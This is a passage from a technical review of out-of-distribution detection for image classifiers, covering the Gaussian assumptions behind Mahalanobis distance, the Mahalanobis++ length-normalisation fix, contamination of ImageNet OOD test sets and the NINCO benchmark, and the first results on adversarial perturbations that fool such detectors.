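Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Müller and Hein test both assumptions on the training embeddings of several networks. The ViT in the comparison above was trained with augreg, a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation, and its embeddings fit both assumptions unusually well.

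### Lengths that vary too much

A Gaussian in many dimensions leaves little room for lengths to vary. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of $\Sigma$, and $\mu_i$ the class mean's component along it. The squared length of an embedding then has

$$\text{mean } \sum_i (\lambda_i + \mu_i^2) \qquad \text{and variance } \sum_i (2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i).$$

SwinV2-B embeddings have 1,024 numbers. If every $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ were 1, the squared length would average 2,048 with a standard deviation of about 78, so nearly all embeddings in the class would have lengths between 42 and 48.

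Müller and Hein drew random points from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to SwinV2's training embeddings, then compared their lengths with those of the real embeddings. The lengths of the random points varied little around their averages. The real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. For the augreg ViT, the real lengths were roughly what the Gaussians predicted.

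Quantile plots show how closely a model's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. The embeddings are centered by subtracting their class means, and their values along one direction are divided by the standard deviation. The plot then compares the sorted results with the values expected from a standard normal distribution. Gaussian data would form a straight diagonal line, with about 80 of the 1.28 million training images more than four standard deviations from the mean. SwinV2 and DeiT3 strayed far from the line at the ends, while the augreg ViT stayed close to it.

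The quantile plots can't fully separate the two assumptions, because they pool images from all classes, and a mixture of Gaussian classes with different variances also has heavy tails. The variation in length within single classes is more direct evidence that the classes aren't Gaussian.

### One covariance matrix for a thousand classes

If two one-dimensional classes of equal size have variances of 1 and 9, their pooled variance is 5. A point 6 units from the mean of either class then gets a squared distance of $36/5 = 7.2$. But 6 units is six standard deviations for the first class, which almost no members reach, and two for the second, where about one member in 20 lies at least that far out.

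A cut-off that accepts 95% of the images from these two classes falls about 4.9 units from each mean. It rejects one in ten images from the wide class and almost none from the narrow one. An OOD image can lie nearly five standard deviations from the narrow class's mean and still be accepted.

To measure this mismatch in a real network, Müller and Hein compare each class's own covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ with the pooled one:

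$$D_c = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[(u^\top A_c\, u)^2\right], \qquad A_c = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

Here $u$ is a random unit vector. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ on both sides rescales the space so that the pooled variance is 1 in every direction, so $u^\top A_c\, u$ is the fraction by which the class's variance along $u$ differs from the pooled variance. The reported score averages $D_c$ over all classes. If every class's variance differed from the pooled variance by 50% in every direction, the score would be 0.25.

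The score was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. Class variances typically differed from the pooled value by about half in the first two models and by a little over a fifth in the ViT. Chance can't explain these differences, because with about 1,280 training images per class, sampling error alone would give Gaussian classes a score of around 0.002.

The mismatch also shows in which in-distribution images SwinV2's detector rejects. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of ImageNet test images, the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. Rejecting 5% at random would cover about 923 classes, because each class has only 50 test images. That makes 923 a fairer target than the 1,000 Müller and Hein treat as ideal.

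### Short embeddings pass as familiar

In SwinV2, an image's Mahalanobis distance depends largely on the length of its embedding. Müller and Hein plotted the two against each other and found that distance increased with length for both ImageNet and NINCO images. Many NINCO images had fairly short embeddings, so the detector accepted them. Long ID embeddings make this worse because the cut-off has to be high enough to accept most of them.

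To test the effect of length directly, they multiplied every NINCO embedding by a factor $\alpha$, which changes its length but not its direction, and left the ImageNet embeddings alone. The detector rejected every NINCO image at twice the original length. It accepted every one from about half the length down to $\alpha = 0$, where each embedding is a vector of zeros.

Expanding the squared distance from a scaled embedding to a class mean $\mu$ explains the pattern:

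$$(\alpha h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\alpha h - \mu) = \alpha^2\, h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - 2\alpha\, \mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu.$$

An image that matches no class well has a small middle term, so its distance is mostly the first term, which grows with the square of the embedding's length. Suppose the three products $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, $\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$ and $\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$ are 1,500, 100 and 300. The squared distance is then 1,600 at full length, 575 at half length and 300 at zero. The average squared distance from a training image to its own class mean is 1,024, or 1 per dimension, so the shortened embedding scores as more familiar than a typical training image.

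SwinV2's detector accepts a vector of zeros because its squared distance to the class mean, $\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$, is below the cut-off for at least one class. The zero vector would be an obvious outlier if each class were a tight cloud around a mean far from the origin. Variation in the length of the feature vectors probably contributes, because it stretches each class along the line from the origin to its mean. This raises the pooled variance along those lines and shrinks the measured distance.

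Some obviously unfamiliar images are accepted as in-distribution for the same reason. Black or single-colour images often have short embeddings, and SwinV2-B failed 10 of 17 tests that use similar synthetic images, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each of those 10 tests. Müller and Hein suggest that images with little variation cause small activations throughout the network. That can't be the whole explanation for a model with a final layer normalisation, which would scale uniformly small activations back up.

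### Do unfamiliar images have shorter embeddings?

Several earlier detectors rely on familiar images having larger feature norms than unfamiliar ones. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) scores an image by the norm of its features at a chosen block of the network, on the grounds that training forces the network to produce large norms for the images it sees. *T2FNorm* (2023) argues that ReLU units activate when they detect features of the known classes, so an unfamiliar image, which has fewer of those features, should leave more units at zero and have a smaller norm.

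Müller and Hein found that OOD images do not always have shorter embeddings than in-distribution images in off-the-shelf ImageNet models. NINCO images often had longer embeddings than ImageNet images, whether or not the model had extra pretraining, while synthetic noise tended to have shorter ones. Müller and Hein note that Park and colleagues, who found shorter embeddings for OOD images in 2023, mostly used simple networks trained for a very long time.

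The ReLU argument is also weak for a ViT, because the embedding comes from a layer normalisation and can have negative entries. A detector that flags images with short embeddings would therefore catch noise on many of these models but tend to accept photographs of new objects. Plain Mahalanobis distance has roughly the opposite weakness, because it is more likely to accept an image whose embedding is short.

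*T2FNorm* also argues against normalising features at detection time, because doing so makes OOD features resemble those of ID images. But its method trains the network on normalised features so that the unnormalised length becomes informative, whereas Müller and Hein work with models that had no such training.

### Where the length can vary

Layer normalisation gives every vector of 768 numbers a length of 27.7, but the learned scale that follows it can reintroduce large differences in length. Suppose the scale is 0.5 for half of the numbers and 2 for the other half. An embedding concentrated in the first half ends up with length 13.9 and one concentrated in the second half with length 55.4, so two embeddings that differed only in direction before the scaling now also differ fourfold in length.

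SwinV2 has a second source of variation in embedding length. It has no class token, so it normalises each patch token and then averages the tokens to get the embedding. The average is as long as each token if they all point the same way, but only 71% as long if half of them point at right angles to the other half. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, averages first and normalises afterwards, so only the learned scale and shift can alter the length.

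But pooling cannot be the main explanation. DeiT3 ends like an ordinary ViT, with layer normalisation and a class token, yet a shared covariance fits its classes nearly as badly as it fits SwinV2's. Müller and Hein also compared four ViT-B/16 models with identical architectures. Feature vector lengths varied strongly in three of them and were nearly constant only in the augreg model.

One of the other three, augreg2, started from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint as augreg, but its fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k differed, including in learning rate and augmentation. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 85.1%, but its FPR95 on NINCO was 69.8%, compared with 31.3% for augreg. Fine-tuning alone can therefore make the plain Mahalanobis detector much worse without hurting classification, which agrees with the sensitivity to learning rate that the same two researchers found in 2024. They do not explain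 why augreg's fine-tuning keeps the lengths so even.

### Scaling every embedding to length one

The repair, Mahalanobis++, divides each training embedding by its length before estimating the class means and shared covariance matrix, as Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector does before measuring distances. It scales each new embedding in the same way, so an embedding's length no longer affects its score. Some methods that normalise during training had already combined this step with Mahalanobis distance, but Müller and Hein apply it to models trained in ordinary ways.

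On SwinV2-B, scaling the embeddings to the same length lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Cosine similarity, which also ignores length but has no covariance matrix, reached 45.9%. So discarding length accounts for part of the gain, but fitting a covariance matrix to the scaled embeddings also helps considerably. Relative Mahalanobis distance reached 48.2% without scaling. It may partly correct for length, because a long embedding raises both the class distance and the background distance subtracted from it.

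Scaling also brought the quantile plots closer to the diagonal, and on SwinV2-B it raised the number of classes among the rejected ImageNet images from 634 to 728. The table gives the variance deviation score and the FPR95 on NINCO for eight base-size models, all with pretraining beyond ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXtV2 is the only convolutional model.

| Model | Deviation, plain | Deviation, scaled | FPR95, plain | FPR95, scaled |
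|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| EVA02-B/14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B/16, MIIL | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

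Every model whose deviation score fell became a better detector, but the score does not predict which models fail to begin with. ConvNeXtV2 and EVA02 fit a shared covariance nearly as badly as SwinV2, yet plain Mahalanobis distance works about as well on them as on the augreg ViT. The worst detector in the table, augreg2, has one of the lower scores. Violated assumptions therefore partly explain SwinV2's failure, but a model can violate them and still do well.

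Across the 44 ImageNet models tested, scaling lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 41.9% for ViM, the best method not based on Mahalanobis distance. Scaling helped all but three models. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and the base and large augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whose FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%, respectively. Their feature lengths were already well behaved, so scaling had little to correct and removed any useful information the lengths held. Scaling barely helped a small augreg ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k (49.3% to 49.2%).

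On CIFAR-100, the average over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. This average drop of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the 7.6 points on ImageNet, although Müller and Hein describe the CIFAR-100 gains as smaller.

The scaled version does not always outperform other methods. On SSB-hard, it cut SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 81.4% to 62.0%, but the energy score's was lower still, at 47.8%. It also doesn't always fix the failures on synthetic images. The number of failed tests fell from 10 to zero for SwinV2-B and from 14 to zero for the CLIP model, but rose from 14 to 15 for a DeiT3-B pretrained only on ImageNet-1k.

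### Later tests of the repair

Janiak and colleagues divide each embedding by a power of its length, $h / \lVert h \rVert^{\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves embeddings unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ scales them all to length one, as Mahalanobis++ does. With $\beta = 0.5$, a 4-to-1 ratio between two embeddings' lengths shrinks to 2 to 1, while a negative $\beta$ increases the ratio. They searched values from −2 to 2 and found that the best $\beta$ varied widely across models and OOD sets and was sometimes negative.

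The rule for choosing $\beta$ needs only ID images. It multiplies the number of directions in which an embedding's close neighbours spread out by a measure of how steeply within-class variance falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. It picks the $\beta$ at which this product has its clearest peak or trough. The table gives the average FPR95 over five OOD sets, first for some of the models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k and then for all 12 transformers tested.

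| Model | Plain | Length one |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21k | 25.3% | 28.2% |
| DeiT3-B, ImageNet-21k | 37.6% | 35.6% |
| CLIP, ImageNet-12k | 33.5% | 27.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% |

The chosen $\beta$ brought the average down to 35.3%. Picking the better of the two columns for each of the 12 models would give 35.5%, so most of the benefit comes from knowing whether to normalise. Making that choice would require OOD images, but the rule for choosing $\beta$ does not. For the two ViTs that scaling harms, the rule's results were within 0.1 points of the plain detector's.

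The average gain from scaling was 1.2 points here, compared with 7.6 in the original work. Part of the reason is that SwinV2 and the convolutional networks were not included. But DeiT3-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining also gained less, 2.0 points compared with 7.3, perhaps because the two groups used different checkpoints. In both studies, scaling helps most transformers and hurts some ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

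*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* attributes the instability of Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet to embeddings that suit it poorly, rather than to a flaw in the idea behind it. In the paper's own tests on smaller datasets, though, the best-performing scores for fine-tuned ViTs were mostly ones that measure how well a lower-dimensional subspace reconstructs the embedding.

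*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) builds on the scaled distance by adding a term for how much an image's distances vary from class to class. Suppose two images are each 5 from their nearest class, but the first is 20 from every other class and the second only 7. Mahalanobis++ scores them equally. The first has the pattern Kim and Yoon found in familiar images, which are close to one class and far from the rest. They report that MahaVar had the best average results of the methods they tested on ImageNet, across a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B.

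Their theoretical argument fits the ViT less well because it assumes that training makes all class means equally far apart. For 1,000 classes, that requires at least 999 dimensions, and a ViT-B embedding has 768. They give this as the reason the variance separates ID from OOD images less clearly on ViT-B.

*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which concerns anomalies in tissue images, applies the scaling to ViT embeddings. It measures the distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest one and gives each predicted class its own cut-off. The separate cut-offs address part of the shared-covariance problem. In the one-dimensional example, they would fall about 2 units from the narrow class and 5.9 from the wide one, so images almost five standard deviations from the narrow class would no longer be accepted as part of it. With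 hundreds of dimensions, a separate cut-off corrects for how widely a class spreads overall but not for the directions in which it spreads.

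## Do the test sets measure what they claim to?

The error rates in the previous sections are accurate only if the OOD images contain none of the model's classes. If an image labeled OOD shows a zebra, and "zebra" is one of those classes, the evaluation counts an error when the detector correctly accepts the image. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found such images in every ImageNet OOD test set they examined. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a replacement.

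### Known classes in the OOD sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD for ImageNet only if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each test set and excluded those they couldn't decide on, at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
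| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap with ImageNet is in the class names. Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has "hay", while the fungi in Species, a collection of iNaturalist photographs, largely coincide with ImageNet's "mushroom". Other images happen to contain an ImageNet object, such as an image labelled "sky" that has an aeroplane in it or one labelled "striped" that shows a zebra.

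Filtering out classes by name misses images that happen to show an ImageNet class. Galil and colleagues filtered overlapping classes out of their benchmark, C-OOD. Wang and colleagues dropped four texture categories that overlapped with ImageNet classes before testing ViM, but about 20% of the remaining images still showed an ImageNet class.

The Places set in the table is a subset of Places365. Its makers chose 50 categories that they believed were absent from ImageNet, so the full dataset probably overlaps with ImageNet at least as much. Fort et al. and Hendrycks et al. both tested ImageNet models against Places365, so their AUROCs probably understate how well the detectors recognise unfamiliar scenes.

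### How mislabelled images change a score

Suppose a share $q$ of the OOD set actually shows known classes. If a detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $f$ of the truly OOD ones, its measured false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = q\,a + (1 - q)\,f.$$

For SSB-hard, $q$ is 0.416. A detector that accepts 90% of the images with known objects and 20% of the OOD images has a measured rate of 49.1%. A detector that accepts only 60% of the images with known objects and 30% of the OOD images is worse on both counts, but its measured rate is lower, at 42.5%, so the evaluation ranks it first.

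*In or Out?* gives examples of out-of-distribution test images that contain in-distribution objects. One photograph, labelled "flying fox", has oranges in the background. A ViT recognises the oranges with enough softmax confidence to pass the cut-off, which counts as a false positive. A ResNet-50 mistakes the same image for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence is so low that the detector rejects the image, which counts as a correct rejection.

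Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered the ViT's FPR95 by 25.6 points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made Mahalanobis distance's advantage look smaller than it was. With one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained an ImageNet object.

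Rozumnyi and colleagues recently tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. The lowest FPR95 on the full Places set was 25.3%. If 59.5% of the images contain a known object, the detector with that score accepts at most about 43% of those images. A detector that recognised known objects as reliably in Places as in ImageNet would accept about 95% of them, so its FPR95 would be at least 56%. Choosing the detector with the lowest FPR95 on Places therefore partly favours detectors that miss known objects in the background.

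### The 64 classes of NINCO

NINCO has 64 classes, 35 of them from Species. The others include foods, household objects and scenes. For each image, Bitterwolf and colleagues displayed a ViT's five most likely ImageNet classes as a reminder of what to look for. They removed any image that showed or might have shown an ImageNet object, and any in which the supposed OOD object didn't appear, such as photographs of animal tracks.

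They also had to decide what each ImageNet class covers. The label for orangutans includes the general word "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits only the general word, so they would not count it as OOD. They do count the northern elephant seal as OOD, because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion.

Bitterwolf and colleagues chose varied and difficult classes rather than a random sample of what a deployed model might see, which they say is impossible to obtain. Their summary measure averages the FPR95 over classes, so the 31 photographs of horse hoof clams count as much as the 176 of two-toed amphiumas, a kind of salamander.

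Results for individual classes can differ greatly from this average. A ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining and Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often classifying them as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. The fur seals are distinguishable in principle, since a ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21k images labelled 92% of them "fur seal".

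Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance also failed on different classes. On the same ViT, softmax accepted 97% of Windsor chair images as in-distribution, while Mahalanobis distance accepted only 15.5%. For high heels, softmax accepted 46.5% and Mahalanobis distance 79.8%.

### Eleven detectors on 26 classifiers

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran eleven detectors on 26 ImageNet classifiers, both transformers and convolutional networks. The table gives the average FPR95 over NINCO's classes for seven of the transformers. All take 384 × 384-pixel images except SwinV2, which takes 256 × 256. "Relative cosine" is the softmax version of cosine similarity described earlier.

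| Model | Extra pretraining | Softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 51.9% | 37.8% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 62.7% | 45.0% |
| ViT-B | None | 69.5% | 67.7% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 51.1% | 41.1% | 62.8% | 53.8% | 61.9% | 48.2% |
| SwinV2-B | None | 69.9% | 67.6% | 63.9% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 62.0% |
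| DeiT3-B | ImageNet-21k | 61.8% | 56.0% | 53.9% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| DeiT3-B | None | 67.3% | 72.8% | 64.0% | 59.4% | 74.4% | 56.9% |
| ViT-B | CLIP and ImageNet-12k | 48.8% | 43.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 39.1% |

Mahalanobis distance on the ViT-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining had the lowest rate in the comparison, 27.5%, but it beat softmax confidence on only 15 of the 26 classifiers. The energy score beat softmax on 11, and nearest neighbours did so on 10. Relative Mahalanobis distance and the two cosine scores were more dependable, each beating softmax on 22 or 23 classifiers, though often by only a few points.

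How well scores based only on the logits performed depended heavily on pretraining. The maximum logit beat softmax on all nine classifiers with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The energy score did worse than softmax on eleven of the twelve classifiers with no extra pretraining, by as much as 24 points on a ConvNeXt.

Detection with softmax confidence improved roughly in line with classification accuracy. When each model used its best detector instead, the link with accuracy disappeared, and the models trained only on ImageNet-1k all performed about equally well. For every classifier but one, the best detector used the embedding. Bitterwolf and colleagues infer that pretraining helps both by improving accuracy and by giving the embeddings a more useful structure.

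The NINCO paper also checks for overlap between test classes and pretraining data, a problem that affects other tests of pretrained models. Most NINCO classes have a counterpart in ImageNet-21k, but the benefit of pretraining was not substantially different for the classes without one. This is mildly reassuring, but only a small minority of the 64 classes lack a counterpart, so the check could easily miss a real effect.

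### Black, striped and noisy images

Photographs of new objects don't cover everything a camera might produce, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 synthetic tests of 400 images each. The tests include black, white, grey and single-colour images, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, and ImageNet photographs with shuffled pixels. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the usual 95% cut-off.

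The table shows the number of failures for three transformers, all taking 384 × 384-pixel images.

| Detector | ViT-B, ImageNet-21k pretraining | ViT-B, no extra pretraining | DeiT3-B, no extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Maximum logit | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| ViM | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0 | 5 | 14 |

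On the ViT-B without extra pretraining, relative Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, grey and white image, although it was the best of the eleven detectors for that model on NINCO. Plain Mahalanobis distance rejected all the black and white images but accepted 80.8% of the grey ones. Softmax confidence rejected all three kinds but failed on busier images, accepting 43.8% of the photographs with shuffled pixels and 26.2% of the images with horizontal stripes.

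These failures matter in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce a blank image. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. Blank images have embeddings with small norms, which explains some of the Mahalanobis failures.

The number of failures is a rough measure. Softmax failed one stripe test on the ViT-B without extra pretraining by accepting 10.5% of the images, while Mahalanobis distance passed another at 9.8%. The tests also overlap, because black and white are extreme shades of grey, so one weakness can make a detector fail several of them. The 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so that test in effect checks whether the detector accepts one particular input.

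### A new class or a new style?

Even when a test set contains no known objects, its photographs can look different from ImageNet's, and a detector might respond to the change of source or style instead of the new classes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to separate the two effects with 31,807 images from 637 ImageNet-21k classes, collected in the same way as ImageNet-1k.

They removed broader and narrower versions of ImageNet-1k classes, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream". They also removed every kind of organism, because the category system behind ImageNet handles living things inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" includes pictures of cattle but is not listed as a broader class than cattle. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand to avoid pairs that look alike in photographs, such as violin and viola. They spent six more hours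 removing mislabelled images.

For comparison they used ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as sketches, paintings and cartoons. They divided the images in each set into 100 groups by distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured by a separate network trained without labels. They then scored all the images with detectors on a ResNet-50. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and other recent detectors separated ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet photographs better than they separated ImageNet-OOD. These detectors were more sensitive to a new style than to a new class of object, and this bias was stronger than with softmax confidence.

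Even small changes to an image can affect its out-of-distribution score. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's prediction, but the image's ViM score fell by 38.4% in rank relative to the ImageNet-OOD images. Detectors on randomly initialised networks also responded strongly to changes in style. Those networks had learned no classes, so the detectors must respond partly to general properties of the image.

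ImageNet-OOD and NINCO test different kinds of recognition, since at least 37 of NINCO's 64 classes are organisms and ImageNet-OOD has none. This may explain why their results seem to conflict. In tests of nine detectors across 13 architectures, the newer detectors improved very little on softmax confidence for ImageNet-OOD, whereas on NINCO, Mahalanobis distance nearly halved the error of softmax on a pretrained ViT.

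Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also found that newer detectors improved their scores on earlier benchmarks mainly by accepting more misclassified ID images, not by catching more OOD ones. Suppose a classifier mistakes one known breed of dog for another, with low confidence. In a test for new classes, rejecting the photograph counts as an error because the dog is ID, even though rejecting it would catch the classifier's mistake. A detector that accepts more of these images therefore scores better but lets more of the classifier's wrong answers through.

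### Audits from 2026

Taking new classes from ImageNet-21k reduces differences in style, but many vision transformers have already trained on those classes. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, warns that pretrained models may have trained on images similar to those in both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, which would inflate the models' results. It also argues that neither set lets researchers control how similar the known and unknown classes are.

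A different kind of leak can occur when researchers fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that designated one of the model's trained classes as OOD but left that class's images in the data used to fit the detector. Under a distance-based score, images from that class can then rank as more familiar than the ID ones. The warning sign is a class that a classifier trained with labels can easily identify but the detector can't. This mistake reverses the ranking, whereas the contamination in older ImageNet sets mainly raises the false positive rate.

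Rozumnyi and colleagues also compared the ImageNet sets by testing 21 detectors on EVA02-L. The lowest FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, 12.2% on the cleaned samples from the older sets, and 65.0% on their own Fi-ImageNet-1k. Because Fi-ImageNet-1k has only 655 images, the last figure has a margin of error of just under 4 points, which is far too small to explain the gap. But the set contains only images that had already misled the people who built ImageNet, so it probably overstates the difficulty of ordinary unfamiliar images.

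The audit by Rozumnyi and colleagues also shows that careful people can disagree about what is OOD. An earlier team had marked 474 validation images as belonging to no ImageNet class. The audit's annotators, who used image search and a language model, found an ImageNet object in 197 of them and could not decide about another 72. Hand-checking makes a test set much cleaner, but some errors are likely to remain even in sets such as NINCO.

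### From a benchmark score to alarms in use

Even with perfect labels, most of a detector's alarms can be false when OOD images are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, the 95% cut-off produced 495 false alarms. The augreg ViT-B/16 with Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO. At that rate, it would catch about 69 of the 100 OOD images, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

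A detector with a perfect FPR95 of zero would catch all 100 OOD images but still raise the same 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. If the OOD images were as hard to detect as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, where the best detector on a ViT-B/16 had an FPR95 of 69.0%, that detector would catch 31 of the 100, and about one alarm in 17 would be correct.

This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because they contain so many OOD images. If all 5,879 NINCO images are mixed with the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, about 62% of the first detector's alarms are correct. In use, about 6.8% of images would have to be OOD for half of its alarms to be correct.

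Accepting 99% of ID images instead of 95% would cut the false alarms from 495 to 99, but the detector would also miss more of the 100 OOD images. If it still caught 40, about 29% of its alarms would be correct. An operator can't tell from the FPR95 whether it would catch 40 or only 10, and so has to test the detector at the cut-off it will use.

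## Can small deliberate changes to an image defeat the detectors?

The error rates so far come from images that nobody designed to fool a detector. Someone who can alter an image they want accepted can search for a version that the detector gets wrong. A low average error rate is no protection if such a version exists. The blank and noisy images in the previous section are a separate problem because they can occur without an attacker.

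### What the attacker may change and what they know

An attacker can raise or lower a detector's score. Raising the score of an OOD image makes the detector accept it, so the classifier assigns a known class to an object that belongs to none of them. Lowering the score of an ID image makes the detector reject it, which could overwhelm an operator with false alarms. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) define both attacks and test them separately in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*.

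The usual limit on the change is a maximum shift per pixel. If colour values run from 0 to 1, no value in the altered image $x'$ may differ from the original by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon.$$

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 1/255$ lets a value of 120 become anything from 119 to 121. A common limit in robustness tests is 8/255, about 3% of the range. The limit is meant to keep the content of the image the same, so that an OOD image stays OOD.

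Studies also differ in how much access they give the attacker. In a white-box test the attacker has full access to the model, while in a black-box test they can only submit images and see the results. White-box access is the stricter assumption, but it is plausible for vision transformers because many start from public checkpoints. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) also note in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* that altered images often work on models other than the one the attacker used.

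Lorenz and colleagues distinguish images altered to make the classifier mislabel them from images altered to fool the OOD detector itself, and they test the first kind. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, and Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, test attacks on the detector and include vision transformers. The main tests in all four studies assume white-box access.

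| Study | Models | Images altered | Target of the attack | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | ViT-L/16, a hybrid ViT, CLIP | OOD | The detector's score | 1/255 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | A ViT, CLIP and others | ID and OOD | The detector's score | 8/255 on small images |
| Stoica and colleagues | ResNet-18 | ID or OOD | The score underlying the detector | 8/255 |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Mainly ResNets | ID | The classifier's label | 8/255 on CIFAR, 4/255 on ImageNet |

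### Why an invisible change can move the score

Softmax confidence and embedding distance are both smooth functions of the pixels, so a tiny change to one colour value changes the score slightly, and the effects of many tiny changes add up. If $g_i$ is the slope of the score with respect to the $i$-th colour value, the largest possible shift in the score is roughly

$$|\Delta s| \approx \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i|.$$

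A colour image of 384 × 384 pixels has 442,368 values, so this sum can be large even when every slope is small. In Fort's Mahalanobis detector, a typical CIFAR-100 image has a squared distance of about 1,000 and a typical CIFAR-10 image about 2,800. If the slopes average 1 in size, moving one colour value across its whole range would change the distance by about one unit. With $\epsilon = 1/255$, the largest combined shift would be about 1,735, nearly the whole gap between those two distances. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the distance by only two or three units. A detector can therefore work well on images with faint camera noise and still fail against a deliberate change.

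Ordinary training does nothing to keep these slopes small. A model can classify its training images correctly even if its scores change steeply near them. Mahalanobis distance uses class means and a covariance matrix computed from the same unaltered images. It can magnify a small movement of the embedding because it divides by the variance, which is tiny in some directions.

### What a shift of 1/255 did to a large ViT

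Fort tested a ViT-L/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. He altered 128 OOD images to defeat each detection score in turn, then compared them with unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

| Detector | OOD set | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | CIFAR-10 | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with class names | CIFAR-10 | 94.68% | Below 10% |
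| Mahalanobis | SVHN | 99.40% | 34.47% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | SVHN | 97.19% | 43.22% |

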